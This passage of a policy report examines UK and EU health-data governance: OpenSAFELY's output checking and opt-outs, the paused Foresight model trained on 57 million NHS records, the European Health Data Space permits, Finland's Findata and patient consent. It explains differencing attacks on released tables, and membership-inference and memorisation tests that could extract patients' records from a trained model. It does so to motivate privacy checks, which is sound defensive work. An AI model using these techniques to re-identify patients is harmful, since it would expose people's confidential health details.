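Differencing is harder to spot because it involves two tables that are each harmless alone. Suppose Dundee releases a table with 41 bleeds among warfarin patients aged 50 to 69. The researchers then notice they left out a rare diagnosis code, add it, and release a new table with 42. Anyone with both tables knows that exactly one extra patient has the rare diagnosis, and might be able to work out who it is.

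Rounding to the nearest five helps hide the extra patient, since 41 and 42 both become 40. If the true counts were 42 and 43, readers would see 40 and 45. But 40 could stand for any count from 38 to 42, and 45 for any count from 43 to 47, so the true difference could be anything from one to nine. OpenSAFELY also warns researchers that they may have to wait until enough patients have joined or left GP practices before rerunning a study with a small change.

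For rates and survival curves, where a blank cell would break later calculations, OpenSAFELY recommends rounding counts instead. Every count from 1 to 6 becomes 3, every count from 7 to 12 becomes 9, and so on. Zero stays zero, so readers can distinguish no deaths from a few.

OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy*, last updated in October 2025, also bans results that could identify a doctor, a GP practice or a local authority. The ban may cause trouble for the London Borough of Camden, which applied in 2026 to produce health indicators for local authority teams. Researchers who repeatedly request files that break the rules can lose access.

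### How well the checkers do

*Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (Bennett Institute, 2023) gives the fullest figures on the checkers' work. Between July 2021 and October 2022, researchers made 447 requests for release, with a median of five files per request. The checkers answered 91% within seven days and 49% within two. When they timed 75 reviews in late 2022, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour.

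These waits are reasonable, though researchers whose files need changes have to go through another round. The review times are harder to interpret. Ten minutes for five files is two minutes each, which may be enough for a well-explained table with rounded numbers, or may mean the checkers are skimming. The figures don't include how many files the checkers sent back or how many risky ones they missed.

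Using two checkers should help. If each catches 60% of the dangerous files and they make their mistakes independently, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). But they probably miss some of the same files, since they take the same course and read the same explanation from the researcher. The course ends with an exam, which most people who approve access don't have to pass. However, the checkers come from the Bennett Institute, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and the University of Bristol, which all run studies on the platform, so a checker may have to reject a colleague's work.

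SACRO (semi-automated checking of research outputs), an open-source tool, tests tables against the rules as the researcher's code produces them and leaves the decision to a person. This works well for thresholds, which require little judgement, but less well for differencing, because the software would have to compare each new table with every related table already released.

Another option is to blur the records before anyone analyses them. This gives strong privacy guarantees and lets researchers work more freely afterwards, but the Bennett Institute's *Exploring automated output checking with OpenSAFELY* (2021) warns that it inevitably makes the data less useful.

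### Opt-outs and the closure of 2024

Patients in England can ask their GP practice not to let their records be used beyond their own care, a request called a type 1 opt-out. OpenSAFELY didn't have to apply these opt-outs during the pandemic, but since June 2023 it has had to exclude these patients from new projects. OpenSAFELY's *Type One Opt Outs* explains that software adds this exclusion to every ordinary query. The list of exempt older projects is in the public code, so anyone can see if a project is added.

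In 2024 the team found that if a patient moved from a TPP practice to an EMIS practice and opted out there, TPP didn't know, and the patient's old record stayed available to researchers. OpenSAFELY (2024) told users in July that nobody could run new analyses until this was fixed and NHS England had a new data processing agreement with TPP.

The temporary solution was to remove everyone who had left a TPP practice alive. This respected the opt-outs but, as OpenSAFELY (2024) acknowledged in August, distorted the research because people who had died stayed in the data. Suppose a practice had 1,000 patients in 2015, of whom 100 have since died and 300 have moved away. Removing those who moved raises the apparent death rate from 10% to 14%.

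In October, OpenSAFELY (2024) included these patients again unless their TPP record contained an opt-out. A steering group that included medConfidential and patient representatives had agreed to the change. At least at first, the data still included the old records of people who had opted out only after moving. The group had accepted this small failure to respect refusals in exchange for usable data.

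The closure also shows how effectively NHS England can withdraw access. Researchers had no copies of the records, so stopping the software stopped all new use, and no university had to send a deletion certificate. UK Biobank's closure in 2026 couldn't stop the use of copies that projects had already downloaded. The results OpenSAFELY has released can't be recalled either, but they are rounded totals.

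### Beyond COVID-19

In June 2025 the health secretary directed NHS England to open the platform to research on any health topic, as a pilot until 31 March 2027. *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) also lists clinical audit, service evaluation and health surveillance as permitted purposes. The health department, NHS England and a committee of GPs' representatives must all agree to each project that uses the data for planning or policy.

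NHS England's *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (2025), a letter sent in July 2025, told GP practices to instruct their system supplier to make the data available. Over 80% had agreed by January 2026, according to minutes from OpenSAFELY (2026). Practices were legally required to take part, but those that hadn't agreed were still not included, so a GP practice has some real power to refuse on its patients' behalf.

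Researchers could apply from 23 February 2026. In *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*, NHS England listed a fee of £25,000 a year and promised decisions by 31 May. But the GPs gave their advice on Dundee's application and three others on 11 August, more than ten weeks after the deadline. NHS England had asked for it only eight days earlier, so the GPs can't have caused most of the delay.

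Those GPs supported all four applications, but their comments suggest they reviewed them critically. Camden wanted to use GP records to study end-of-life care. The GPs pointed out that practices are no longer paid to keep a register of these patients, so a missing entry may mean only that nobody recorded the care. They also questioned why a bowel cancer study from Nottingham planned to apply the national data opt-out, which the platform doesn't normally require.

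This attention may be hard to sustain as applications increase. In April 2026 NHS England's data advisory group discussed a proposed precedent that would let staff approve OpenSAFELY requests without further senior sign-off or review by the group. The group asked for proper documentation so that it could still review decisions afterwards. Some of the outside scrutiny of projects would then happen after approval instead of before it.

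### Delay and outside assessment

Many of the longest delays have come mainly from contracts and approvals, rather than from checking tables. The EMIS half of the service closed in July 2024 while NHS England negotiated with the company, and it was still closed in January 2026 because they hadn't agreed on funding. In December 2024 OpenSAFELY (2024) apologised to researchers who were waiting for permission to publish, and said that it had reviewed the approval process. People who object to OpenSAFELY because of delays are therefore largely objecting to its contracts and committees, which a platform with downloadable data would also need.

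Working without seeing the data also takes time, and Nab and colleagues admit that it can make problems harder to solve. Dummy data doesn't reproduce the relationships between variables such as age and kidney disease, so researchers can't use it to find out whether a study is feasible.

Researchers have still had 200 COVID-19 projects approved and produced over 90 papers, according to Clifton Rise Family Practice's patient information page, *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*. Bennett Institute's *Essential infrastructure* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic named OpenSAFELY among the systems that had supported the country's work on vaccines and treatments.

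The inquiry's recognition is evidence that the service is useful, not that it is secure. NHS England's December 2025 evaluation was positive, and its advisory group endorsed that conclusion, but NHS England also runs the service. A test in which an outside team tried to get one person's record past the checkers would provide better evidence of security.

### The people who can still see records

Some people have standing access to the records. Engineers at TPP and Optum handle full records with names as part of running GPs' systems. A few of OpenSAFELY's developers at Oxford can also open the pseudonymised records, according to OpenSAFELY's *Security*.

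OpenSAFELY's policy on developers allows them to look at the live system to investigate a fault only in exceptional cases, when they can't get the information from outside it. According to the policy, this route has no facility for taking data out. For routine work on data quality, the developers use tools that are subject to public logging and output checks.

Direct access doesn't appear in the public log, though the record suppliers' own audit files include it. The software also can't enforce opt-outs during direct access. Nab and colleagues say the public log covers all code that has ever run on the real records, which is true of research but not of everything the developers do.

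The Oxford developers' position resembles that of Palantir's administrators, with the important differences that the developers see no names and OpenSAFELY has published the rules for their access. OpenSAFELY could also publish the date and reason each time a developer opens the records directly, so that patients would know how often the exception was used.

### What the platform doesn't allow

OpenSAFELY suits questions that researchers can answer with a table. A researcher studying brain scans may need to look at the real scans, because dummy scans would be little help in finding a tumour.

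OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* also bars most machine learning, including neural networks, random forests and large language models, unless researchers get special permission. This applies even if they don't plan to take the model away. The main reasons are the cost of computing and the difficulty of checking a trained model for patients' details.

This is a serious limitation for AI developers, who may want to take the model itself out of the secure environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that they shouldn't. The campaign group says researchers can build and test a model inside the environment and release only what they learned from it, such as which patients do better on a drug. Doctors could then read and challenge the finding, but a hospital that wanted to use the model on its own patients would still have to run it inside the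 secure environment.

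## Foresight: training a model on 57 million patients' records under a pandemic approval

OpenSAFELY bars most machine learning, but NHS England also runs a separate secure data environment. Researchers there have trained a large AI model, Foresight, on the records of about 57 million people, almost the whole population of England. The model predicts what is likely to happen to a patient next. University College London and King's College London announced the national version in May 2025. NHS England paused the work within a month, after GPs' representatives said they hadn't known about it.

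### How Foresight works

NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares the model to autocomplete. Foresight learns to predict the next event in a medical history, much as ChatGPT learned to predict the next word in a text. Each patient's record becomes a list of codes in date order, such as a diagnosis of diabetes, a prescription for metformin, then an emergency admission. During training, the model receives the start of a list and gives every possible next event a probability. Software then adjusts the model to make the real next event slightly more probable, and repeats this across all the records.

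Researchers usually measure the error, called the loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real event. The loss is 3.0 if the model gave the event a 5% chance, and falls to 1.6 if the model later gives it a 20% chance.

According to the team's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), the trained model can estimate the likelihood of any event in its vocabulary at any point in time. Researchers could use it to study heart attacks and then dementia without retraining it.

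The first version was much smaller. It used doctors' notes from King's College Hospital, from patients with serious mental illness at a south London mental health trust, and from a public American dataset (*Foresight*, 2022). Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the national version builds on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released openly. The national version uses codes instead of notes. Its training data covered over ten billion events of more than 40,000 types between November 2018 and December 2023, or about 175 events per person.

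### An approval inside an approval

In 2020 the NHS began collecting coded GP records for pandemic research, on condition that researchers used them only for purposes related to COVID-19. The collection left out patients with a type 1 opt-out, according to medConfidential's 2025 complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*. The NHS did not apply the national data opt-out, and medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate in the emergency.

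Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity, applied through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre to use these records along with hospital data. The resulting agreement names 16 universities as data controllers and covers a whole programme of research. The programme began with heart disease and COVID-19, and later expanded to health conditions in general and their links with COVID-19.

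Individual projects then needed approval from a board at the centre. According to the centre's rules, as quoted by medConfidential, the board could approve a project, attach conditions or turn it down, and took a month on average. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the public record for Foresight, lists a start date of 3 December 2023 and a latest approval date of 22 December.

| Date | Who considered it | What they considered |
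|---|---|---|
| June 2020 and July 2021 | Profession Advisory Group, made up of GPs | The programme's agreement |
| December 2023 | HDR UK's centre | Foresight |
| February 2024 | NHS England's data advisory group | The programme's agreement |
| May 2025 | NHS England's data advisory group | An update on Foresight, after its launch |
| June 2025 | NHS England's data advisory group | Eight other projects awaiting approval |

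When the dispute began, NHS England said the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the agreement (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). This was true but didn't answer the GPs' complaint. The group had last discussed the agreement 29 months before Foresight's latest approval. Nobody had proposed the model by then, so the group could hardly have advised on it.

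The minutes of 12 June 2025 in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) list 21 earlier meetings at which advisers had discussed the agreement. Only one of those meetings took place after Foresight started, and medConfidential found no mention of the AI project in that meeting's minutes.

HDR UK was therefore the applicant for the agreement, and its own centre decided which projects could use the data. This had some justification, since the board included members of the public and a slower process in 2020 might have led to more deaths. Even medConfidential calls the arrangement reasonable for an emergency. It was harder to defend by the end of 2023, especially for a type of project that NHS England's advisers had not seen before.

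### Whether Foresight was pandemic research

The researchers had a reasonable argument that Foresight counted as COVID-19 research. A doctor who wants to know which patients are most vulnerable to COVID-19 needs to know about their other illnesses, and the pandemic also harmed people who never caught the virus, for example by delaying their operations. Earlier models each predicted one narrow outcome, such as the risk of death after admission with COVID-19. The researchers wrote in their application that a general model could be used to answer new questions quickly in a future pandemic.

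But in the same application they promised "a single model for all diseases in all individuals". The benefits they listed included screening people for disease and simulating clinical trials of changes in medication. NHS England's case study lists use beyond COVID-19 as a future aim, so officials recognised that the existing permission had a limit.

medConfidential says the launch publicity barely mentioned this limit. That seems a little unfair to some of the press, since Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* told readers that the model was restricted to COVID-19 research.

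NHS England's data advisory group applied the limit in June 2025, when NHS England asked it which of eight more projects from HDR UK's centre should go ahead. The group supported four, including one on how patients with an irregular heartbeat used health services before and after the pandemic. A majority opposed the other four, including one on emergency visits for dental problems, because COVID-19 wasn't central enough or the purpose was too broad. The minutes show four projects supported and four opposed, although medConfidential wrote that the group had rejected most of them.

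A model of every disease might well have failed that standard, but nobody can be sure because neither HDR UK nor NHS England asked the group to judge Foresight.

Projects under a single approval can drift from its original purpose without anyone deciding to abandon that purpose. Each new project resembles the last, and reviewers compare it with what they approved last month instead of with the promise made to patients in 2020.

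### The pause and what followed

The Joint GP IT Committee, which represents the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs, asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using data "beyond its scope" (RCGP (2025)). The association's David Wrigley told Pulse that it was unclear whether the correct processes had been followed (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). They objected that GPs, who are data controllers for their patients' records, had lost the chance to ask questions beforehand, but neither said the model had leaked anything.

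NHS England paused Foresight and had its data protection office review the project. Its minutes of 5 June also record that it had already told the researchers not to start new projects under the agreement (NHS England, 2025). In its defence, NHS England said that only approved researchers had worked on the data, inside the secure environment, and that staff checked any results before they left that environment. Amazon and Databricks, which provided the computing, could not see the data or the model.

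The public has learned little about the investigations. NHS England's representative updated the advisory group in a confidential session in August 2025, and the published minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) omit what he said. In September, the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England from someone who had requested it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

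The ICO's report doesn't appear to be public either, so the main account of its findings comes from a critic of the project. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project and that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, but found that the project hadn't followed NHS England's rules. If this is accurate, the findings partly support each side.

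medConfidential disputes the finding about HDR UK. In August 2026 the researchers posted a preprint, a paper that had not yet gone through peer review, in which they credited one of HDR UK's former leaders with coordinating approvals and access. They also told anyone wanting the data to contact HDR UK's centre first. An organisation can handle enquiries without deciding anything, so this is weak evidence. The centre's rules, under which its own board approved or rejected projects, are much better evidence that HDR UK made real decisions.

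The preprint is also the team's fullest account of what it achieved. By the time of the pause, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set. They had predicted direct and indirect outcomes of COVID-19 for a separate group of patients and measured the predictions' accuracy. But they hadn't yet asked NHS England to check the accuracy figures for release, so outsiders still cannot tell whether Foresight works well.

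medConfidential asks what the enthusiastic publicity of 2025 was based on, if no checked results existed. Much of the launch announcement needed no results, because it described what the model "could" do. NHS England went further in its case study, which states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". It should either publish evidence for that sentence or remove it.

The project was still paused when medConfidential wrote about the preprint, and HDR UK had not sought the advisory group's support to restart it. medConfidential reports that a new legal direction in 2026 allowed wider use of the pandemic GP data, which may have reduced one obstacle to restarting. Permission to use the records in future would not settle whether the researchers had permission in 2023.

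### One approval for ten billion events

Approving queries one at a time provides little oversight when the task is to train a model. A reviewer who spent one second on each event would need about 317 years to check a single pass through the training data, and would find a reason to refuse hardly any of them. The danger comes from combining the events, which also makes the model useful.

Approval by dataset gives an official more choices. HDR UK's record lists 29 datasets that the project accessed, including maternity care, mental health services and talking therapies. An official could have allowed access to hospital admissions and refused access to talking therapies. But data minimisation, the rule that researchers should get only the data they need, is hard to apply to a model intended to predict everything. Almost any dataset might improve some prediction, so the applicant has a reason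 to ask for all of them.

Project approval normally works because the project has a specific question. If the University of Dundee wants to compare two blood thinners, a committee can decide whether that is worth doing, and the researchers' code will be useful for little else. Foresight's researchers could choose their questions after training the model, so approval to train it came close to standing access for every question it could be used to answer.

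NHS England could deal with this by approving training and each later use separately. It might let researchers predict hospital admissions after COVID-19 and require a new application before they screened people for dementia. The number of decisions would be manageable, and NHS England could enforce them as long as the model stayed on its computers.

The model stayed in the secure environment. medConfidential understood in July 2025 that it was in a locked folder there. NHS England could therefore stop the researchers from using both the records and the model, as happened when OpenSAFELY closed in 2024. The environment worked well for withdrawing researchers' access, even though the approval process had not worked well.

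### What the model might remember

The researchers worked with records without names, addresses, dates of birth or NHS numbers. NHS England calls such records "de-identified", but, as with UK Biobank's data, a few known facts can be enough to identify someone. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The dates of the births stay in her record, and her friends probably know them.

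Even if births are at least nine months apart, three births in a period of just over five years can fall on about 400 million combinations of dates, far more than the number of women in England. Most women with three births in that period would therefore have a unique combination.

Only someone with access to the records could identify her this way. A trained model creates a different risk because its internal numbers may carry some of the same information out of the environment. Researchers test for this in two main ways.

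The first is membership inference, an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Suppose an attacker already has a patient's history and runs it through the model. Similar patients whose records were not in the training data have an average loss of 2.4, but this patient's loss is 1.1. The lower loss means the model predicted this history unusually well, so it may have trained on it.

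Membership inference is a poor single measure of how dangerous a health model is, because what an attack reveals depends on whose records are in the training data. A successful attack on the national version of Foresight would reveal very little, since almost everyone in England is in the data, but one on a model trained only on the mental health trust's patients would reveal that somebody had a serious mental illness.

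Memorisation is the greater worry with a national model. A model has memorised a record if it can reproduce details it could not have inferred from other patients' records. An attacker might enter the dates on which a woman gave birth to her three children and see what the model predicts next. If it predicts a common illness, it has probably learned a general pattern. If it gives a 60% chance to a rare diagnosis she has, and a version trained without her record gives 1%, it has almost certainly memorised her record.

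medConfidential describes Foresight as a file of several gigabytes. That is too small to hold every record word for word, since ten billion codes chosen from 40,000 types would take up about 19 gigabytes before compression, even without their dates. The file would still have ample room for some unusual records.

Researchers have only begun to measure how much health models reveal about patients. In 2025 Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a publicly available model trained on health records and found that it revealed more about a patient when the attacker already knew more. This suggests that strangers pose less of a risk than relatives. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) argues for applying the audits used on language models to software that generates artificial health records. Neither work includes measurements of Foresight, and the risk depends heavily on how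 a team trains its model.

### Checking a model before it leaves

Staff can't check a trained model by reading it, as they would a table, so they have to test it. GRAIMATTER, a British research project, published recommendations in 2022 for TREs that want to release trained models. SACRO-ML, a toolkit related to the SACRO software for tables, automates some of the tests. In outline, a check works like this:

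1. The researchers say at the start that they want to take a model out, so that the TRE can set aside some records that the model never sees.
2. Staff look at the type of model and its settings. Some simple methods keep real patients' records inside the model, which usually rules out releasing it.
3. Software attacks the model inside the TRE, using records from the training data and records that staff set aside, to see whether it can tell them apart.
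4. Staff weigh the results and decide whether to release the model, ask for changes or keep it inside.

Passing such a test means that the attacks staff tried did not work, but somebody may invent a better attack after the model has left. Some of the best attacks also require staff to train many comparison models, which is practical for a small model that predicts kidney failure but would be very expensive for one the size of Foresight.

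medConfidential complained that the researchers had no plan for proving that Foresight contained no personal data. They didn't need one to experiment inside the environment. They would need one before any hospital could run its own copy, and it would have been sensible to work this out before training, because some protections have to be part of the training itself. One is differential privacy, which limits how much any single patient can affect the model and adds random noise, usually at some cost in accuracy.

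### Opting out after training

If a patient opts out after training ends, NHS England can remove their record from future datasets, but the model has already been trained on it.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a record's influence from a trained model. The dependable method is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch. Developers can reduce the computation by training separate parts of a model on separate groups of patients, so that they retrain only one part. Faster methods adjust the existing model, but nobody can yet guarantee that these methods remove everything from a large model, and a detail that seems forgotten in one test sometimes reappears in another.

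Retraining the model each time a patient withdrew would be unrealistic. If people withdrew at the rate UK Biobank's participants did after the sale listings, about one in 2,700, then about 21,000 of the 57 million would leave. NHS England could instead retrain once a year, excluding the records of everyone who had opted out by then. Opting out would take up to a year to have its full effect, which is slow, but patients would still have a real way to withdraw.

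This would work only while NHS England still had the records and controlled every copy of the model. In June 2025 its advisers warned that the data used to train models under HDR UK's programme would not be readily available after the programme ended. If a patient opted out after that, NHS England might have to either keep the model unchanged or delete it for everyone.

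## The European Health Data Space: permits, single requests and asking patients

Foresight's researchers trained their model under an approval for a whole programme of pandemic research. In the European Union, a team that wants to train a similar model on patients' records will soon need a permit that describes that purpose in detail. The rules are in Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which the EU adopted in February 2025 to create the European Health Data Space. Part of the regulation concerns patients' own care, while Chapter IV covers secondary use, such as research, statistics and AI training. It obliges hospitals, registries and biobanks to supply records for projects that a public authority has approved. Each country must designate at least one such authority, called a health data access body.

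### Two routes to an answer

An applicant can seek a data permit or make a data request. A permit lets named people work on records in a secure processing environment, the EU's term for a TRE. With a data request, the applicant asks for particular statistics and never gets access to the records.

| | Data permit (Article 68) | Data request (Article 69) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant receives | Access to records | Anonymous statistics |
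| Decision | 3 months, or 6 if extended | 3 months |
| Delivery | Up to 3 months for holders to supply data (6 in justified cases), then normally 2 to prepare it | 3 more months where possible |
| Duration | Up to 10 years, extendable once by up to 10 more | One answer |
| Afterwards | Deletion within 6 months of expiry | No records to delete |

A permit combines project approval with standing access, because researchers can run any number of analyses within its terms. A data request is much closer to per-query approval.

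Applicants for a permit must list everyone who will use the data and explain why they need it. The access body must supply anonymised data if that is enough for the purpose, and pseudonymised records only if it isn't (Article 66). It must refuse an application that doesn't meet the requirements. Article 54 also bans some uses, including advertising and decisions about a person's job offers or insurance premiums.

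### One question by each route

Suppose a university wants to know whether older people with diabetes break a hip more often on drug A than on drug B. With a data request, it could have the answer in six months. With a permit, it would wait about eight months for usable records, or 14 with the extensions in the table. The figures below are made up.

| Age | Hip fractures on drug A | Hip fractures on drug B |
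|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | 40 of 4,000 (1%) | 80 of 8,000 (1%) |
| 80 and over | 180 of 6,000 (3%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| All | 220 of 10,000 (2.2%) | 140 of 10,000 (1.4%) |

If the university asks only for totals, drug A looks more than 50% worse. A breakdown by age shows that the drugs are equally safe and that doctors gave drug A to older patients. A competent researcher would ask for age groups at the start, but might realise only after seeing the table that earlier falls or kidney disease matter too. A second request could take another six months. By then a permit holder could have had the records for four months and tried dozens of breakdowns.

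The applicant, the access body and the patient would see different things:

| | With a permit | With a request |
|---|---|---|
| University | Pseudonymised records, inside the secure environment | The table of fractures |
| Access body | The application, logs of the work and every file the university wants to download | The request and the data behind the answer |
| Patient | Public notice of who got access, to which datasets and why | Public notice of the request and the decision |

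Access bodies must publish applications soon after they arrive and decisions within 30 working days, including refusals and the reasons for them (Article 57). The university must normally publish its results within 18 months of finishing. Patients could learn more from this than in most of the English cases, but they would have to look up the notice themselves, and it wouldn't show whether the project included their own record.

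### Training AI models

Article 53 includes the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" among the permitted kinds of scientific research, and mentions AI systems specifically. Both companies and universities can apply. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals.

Developers training a model on individual histories would normally need a permit, since a table of totals would be little use to them. They could take only non-personal data out of the secure environment, and the access body would have to review each download (Article 73). Article 73 doesn't set a test for whether a trained model has memorised anyone's record, so access bodies will need to work out how to check for this.

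Whether the access body judges a model to be non-personal data matters more than when the permit ends. The records must be deleted within six months of expiry, but a developer allowed to take a model out as non-personal data can presumably keep using it indefinitely.

### Opting out, detecting misuse and withdrawing access

Under Article 71, anyone can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse this. An opt-out applies only to permits and requests approved afterwards. If a patient opts out the day after an access body issues a ten-year permit, the project can keep using the record for ten years, and perhaps 20 if the body extends the permit. Opting out also wouldn't undo a model's training, as Foresight's case showed.

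One reason for this limit is that a study is hard to repeat or check if it keeps losing patients. But OpenSAFELY applies opt-outs to every ordinary query on new projects, so a stronger rule is workable.

Countries can also pass laws that let public health bodies, and organisations working for public authorities, use the records of people who have opted out. The purpose must be public health, policymaking, official statistics or research of important public interest, and there must be no other timely and effective way to get the data. Patients will therefore need to know their own country's law to understand which uses their opt-out prevents.

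To help detect misuse, the secure environment must keep logs that identify each user and what they did. Access bodies must keep these logs for as long as auditors need them, and must keep access logs for at least a year. A year is short for a ten-year project, and the Regulation doesn't require anyone to read the logs at set intervals. It does require access bodies to report every two years on their audits of users.

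An access body can revoke a permit, stop the work and exclude the user for up to five years. Taking personal data out of the environment, trying to identify patients or using data for a banned purpose can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. For other uses outside the permit, the maximum is €10 million or 2%. Countries can decide whether public bodies pay fines, which matters because many researchers work for public universities and hospitals.

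### When the rules apply

Most of Chapter IV applies from 26 March 2029. Genetic data, clinical trials, research cohorts and some other categories follow on 26 March 2031. Countries must name their access bodies by 26 March 2027, and the Commission has until the same date to set detailed requirements for secure environments.

The acts of 2026 added detail but did not change the time limits, opt-out or penalties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026) set up a board to help countries apply the rules consistently. In September the Commission invited comments on draft technical rules for the network that will connect national access bodies, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). The draft includes a tool for access bodies to tell one another about enforcement, so that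 a researcher who loses a permit in one country can't apply in another without the access body there knowing. TEHDAS2, a European project that helps countries prepare, has published non-binding specifications for secure environments.

### Findata: permits in practice

Finland passed a similar law in 2019 and set up a permit authority, Findata. Until 2026, researchers had to apply to Findata for records from several public organisations or from a private provider. A hospital could approve the use of its own records.

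Early applicants waited up to 14 months, but the average wait for a decision had fallen to three or four months by 2023, according to TEHDAS's *Finland country visit factsheet* (2023). Quantify (2025), a research company that uses Findata, reports from the authority's review of 2024 that it received 316 applications and made 340 decisions that year, with a median time of 82 days. That median is just within the official limit of three months from a complete application, which is published on Suomi.fi, the Finnish government's service website.

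The decisions included 114 new permits, 183 amendments to permits and 22 decisions on data requests. There were about five new permits for every data request decision, so researchers evidently prefer access to records. The many amendments suggest that projects often change after approval, as they did under the NHS agreements.

Quantify doesn't give the number of refusals. If all 21 decisions outside the three categories were refusals, they would make up about 6% of the total. Some of the decisions on amendments and data requests may also have been refusals. Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of how carefully officials read applications, because applicants can correct or withdraw a weak one before the decision.

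Approval is also a small part of the cost. TEHDAS reported that about 87% of access fees went to the organisations holding the data and 13% to Findata. For example, Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, charges by the hour to extract data, and applicants must also pay for a secure environment (*Data access authorisations*). A quicker permit decision would not remove these charges.

### Whether permits reduced research

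*European health regulations reduce registry-based research* (Brück, Sanmark and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 survey of 430 Finnish doctors. Of these, 79% said getting a permit had become more complex, 64% said research costs had risen and 42% said they had not started a study because of such problems. Another survey, for the health ministry, found that the law had not made it easier to apply or to combine registers.

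Brück and colleagues then counted permits for research on hospital records. They estimated from the trend before the law that four university hospitals would have approved 587 studies in 2023, but the hospitals approved 234. After adding a share of Findata's permits, they put the shortfall at 46.9%.

The fall is probably real, but that figure may be too high. A Findata permit covered between two and three hospitals on average. In their graph of total permits, Brück and colleagues counted each permit once for every hospital it covered, but not in this estimate. Counting that way, with an average of 2.4 hospitals per permit, would give a shortfall of about 28%. Researchers may also have combined several small studies into one large application, in which case fewer permits wouldn't mean less research. And the law took effect just as the pandemic began, so it's hard to be sure what caused the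 fall.

Finland's parliament responded to the complaints with a reform, most of which applied from 1 May 2026. Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use* explains that researchers who want data from several public bodies can now apply either to Findata or to each body separately. Findata can also allow work in a secure environment abroad after assessing the risk. Previously, all approved environments were in Finland, which made it hard to join international studies. The permit law stopped covering clinical trials on 1 January 2026, according to Fimea's *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use* (2025).

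Researchers, rather than Findata, are now responsible for making their results anonymous before taking them out, though they can ask Findata for help. This change may not last, because from March 2029 the European rules will require an access body to review downloads. Finland has relaxed its output check less than three years before it must have one, and UK Biobank's experience suggests that this is risky.

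### Asking the patient each time

None of these permits requires the patient's agreement. Finland relies on opt-outs and doesn't require consent for research on registers, according to slides by Findata's director, Johanna Seppänen. The strictest alternative would be to ask every patient about every project.

Finland's registers cover nearly the whole population. If each of the 114 permits from 2024 had required consent from everyone in the data, a person whose records were relevant to all of them would have received a request about every three days. Few people's records would have been relevant to every permit, but people with several illnesses would have received the most requests, often when they were least able to deal with them.

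Researchers have developed two ways to reduce this burden. With broad consent, a person agrees once to a wide range of future research, and committees then decide on individual projects. UK Biobank's volunteers gave this kind of consent. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye et al., 2015) proposed a website or app where people can see how researchers use their data and change their choices over time. The software would keep each person's preferences attached to their data. Participants might give broad consent to cancer research, for example, and ask to hear about each commercial project. Dynamic consent therefore makes it possible to ask people about every use of their data, but doesn't require it.

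### What happens when researchers ask

Asking patients for consent even once can distort the data. Tu and colleagues (2004) studied a Canadian stroke registry that needed written consent and enrolled 39% of eligible patients in its first phase and 51% in its second. About 7% of enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with 22% of those not enrolled. If half of all patients enrol, the true death rate is about 14%, twice what the registry would show. Many patients were missing because they had died or gone home before a nurse could ask them, not because they had refused.

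Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records, which covered about 160,000 eligible patients. About two-thirds agreed. Those who agreed differed from those who didn't in characteristics such as age and health, but not consistently in one direction. This makes the bias hard to correct, because researchers can't assume that the missing patients are always sicker or poorer.

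The way researchers ask also affects who takes part. Junghans and colleagues (2005) randomly divided 510 English patients with angina into two groups. Patients in the first group had to reply if they wanted to take part in a study, while researchers contacted those in the second unless they declined. In the first group 38% attended the research clinic, compared with 50% in the second, and the patients recruited from the first group were healthier. The study involved a clinic visit, so a simple question about records might get a better response.

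There is less evidence about repeated requests for consent, but responses to UK Biobank's questionnaires give some idea. Galante and colleagues (2016) reported that UK Biobank emailed participants four times in 16 months to ask what they had eaten the day before. About 53% answered at least once, and 16% of those answered all four times, which is about one in twelve of the people invited. A consent question takes less time to answer than a list of meals, but these participants had already volunteered a morning or an afternoon for research, and most patients in a national register have never done so.

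### Autonomy against bias

The argument for asking patients repeatedly is that they can't judge a project nobody has thought of yet. A patient may be happy to help a university study diabetes but object to a company such as Palantir handling the same record. Only the patient knows which uses they would accept, and a committee that approves the project can't learn this from the application.

Evidence suggests that people value being asked. Ludman and colleagues (2010) described how American researchers went back to 1,340 participants in a study of ageing to ask permission to put their data in a government database, and 86% agreed. In interviews with 365 people who had agreed, 90% said it was important to have been asked, and 67% said merely notifying them would have been unacceptable. This is a reason to ask even when people are likely to agree. But these participants were answering one request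 about an unusual use, which is weak evidence that they would welcome many such requests.

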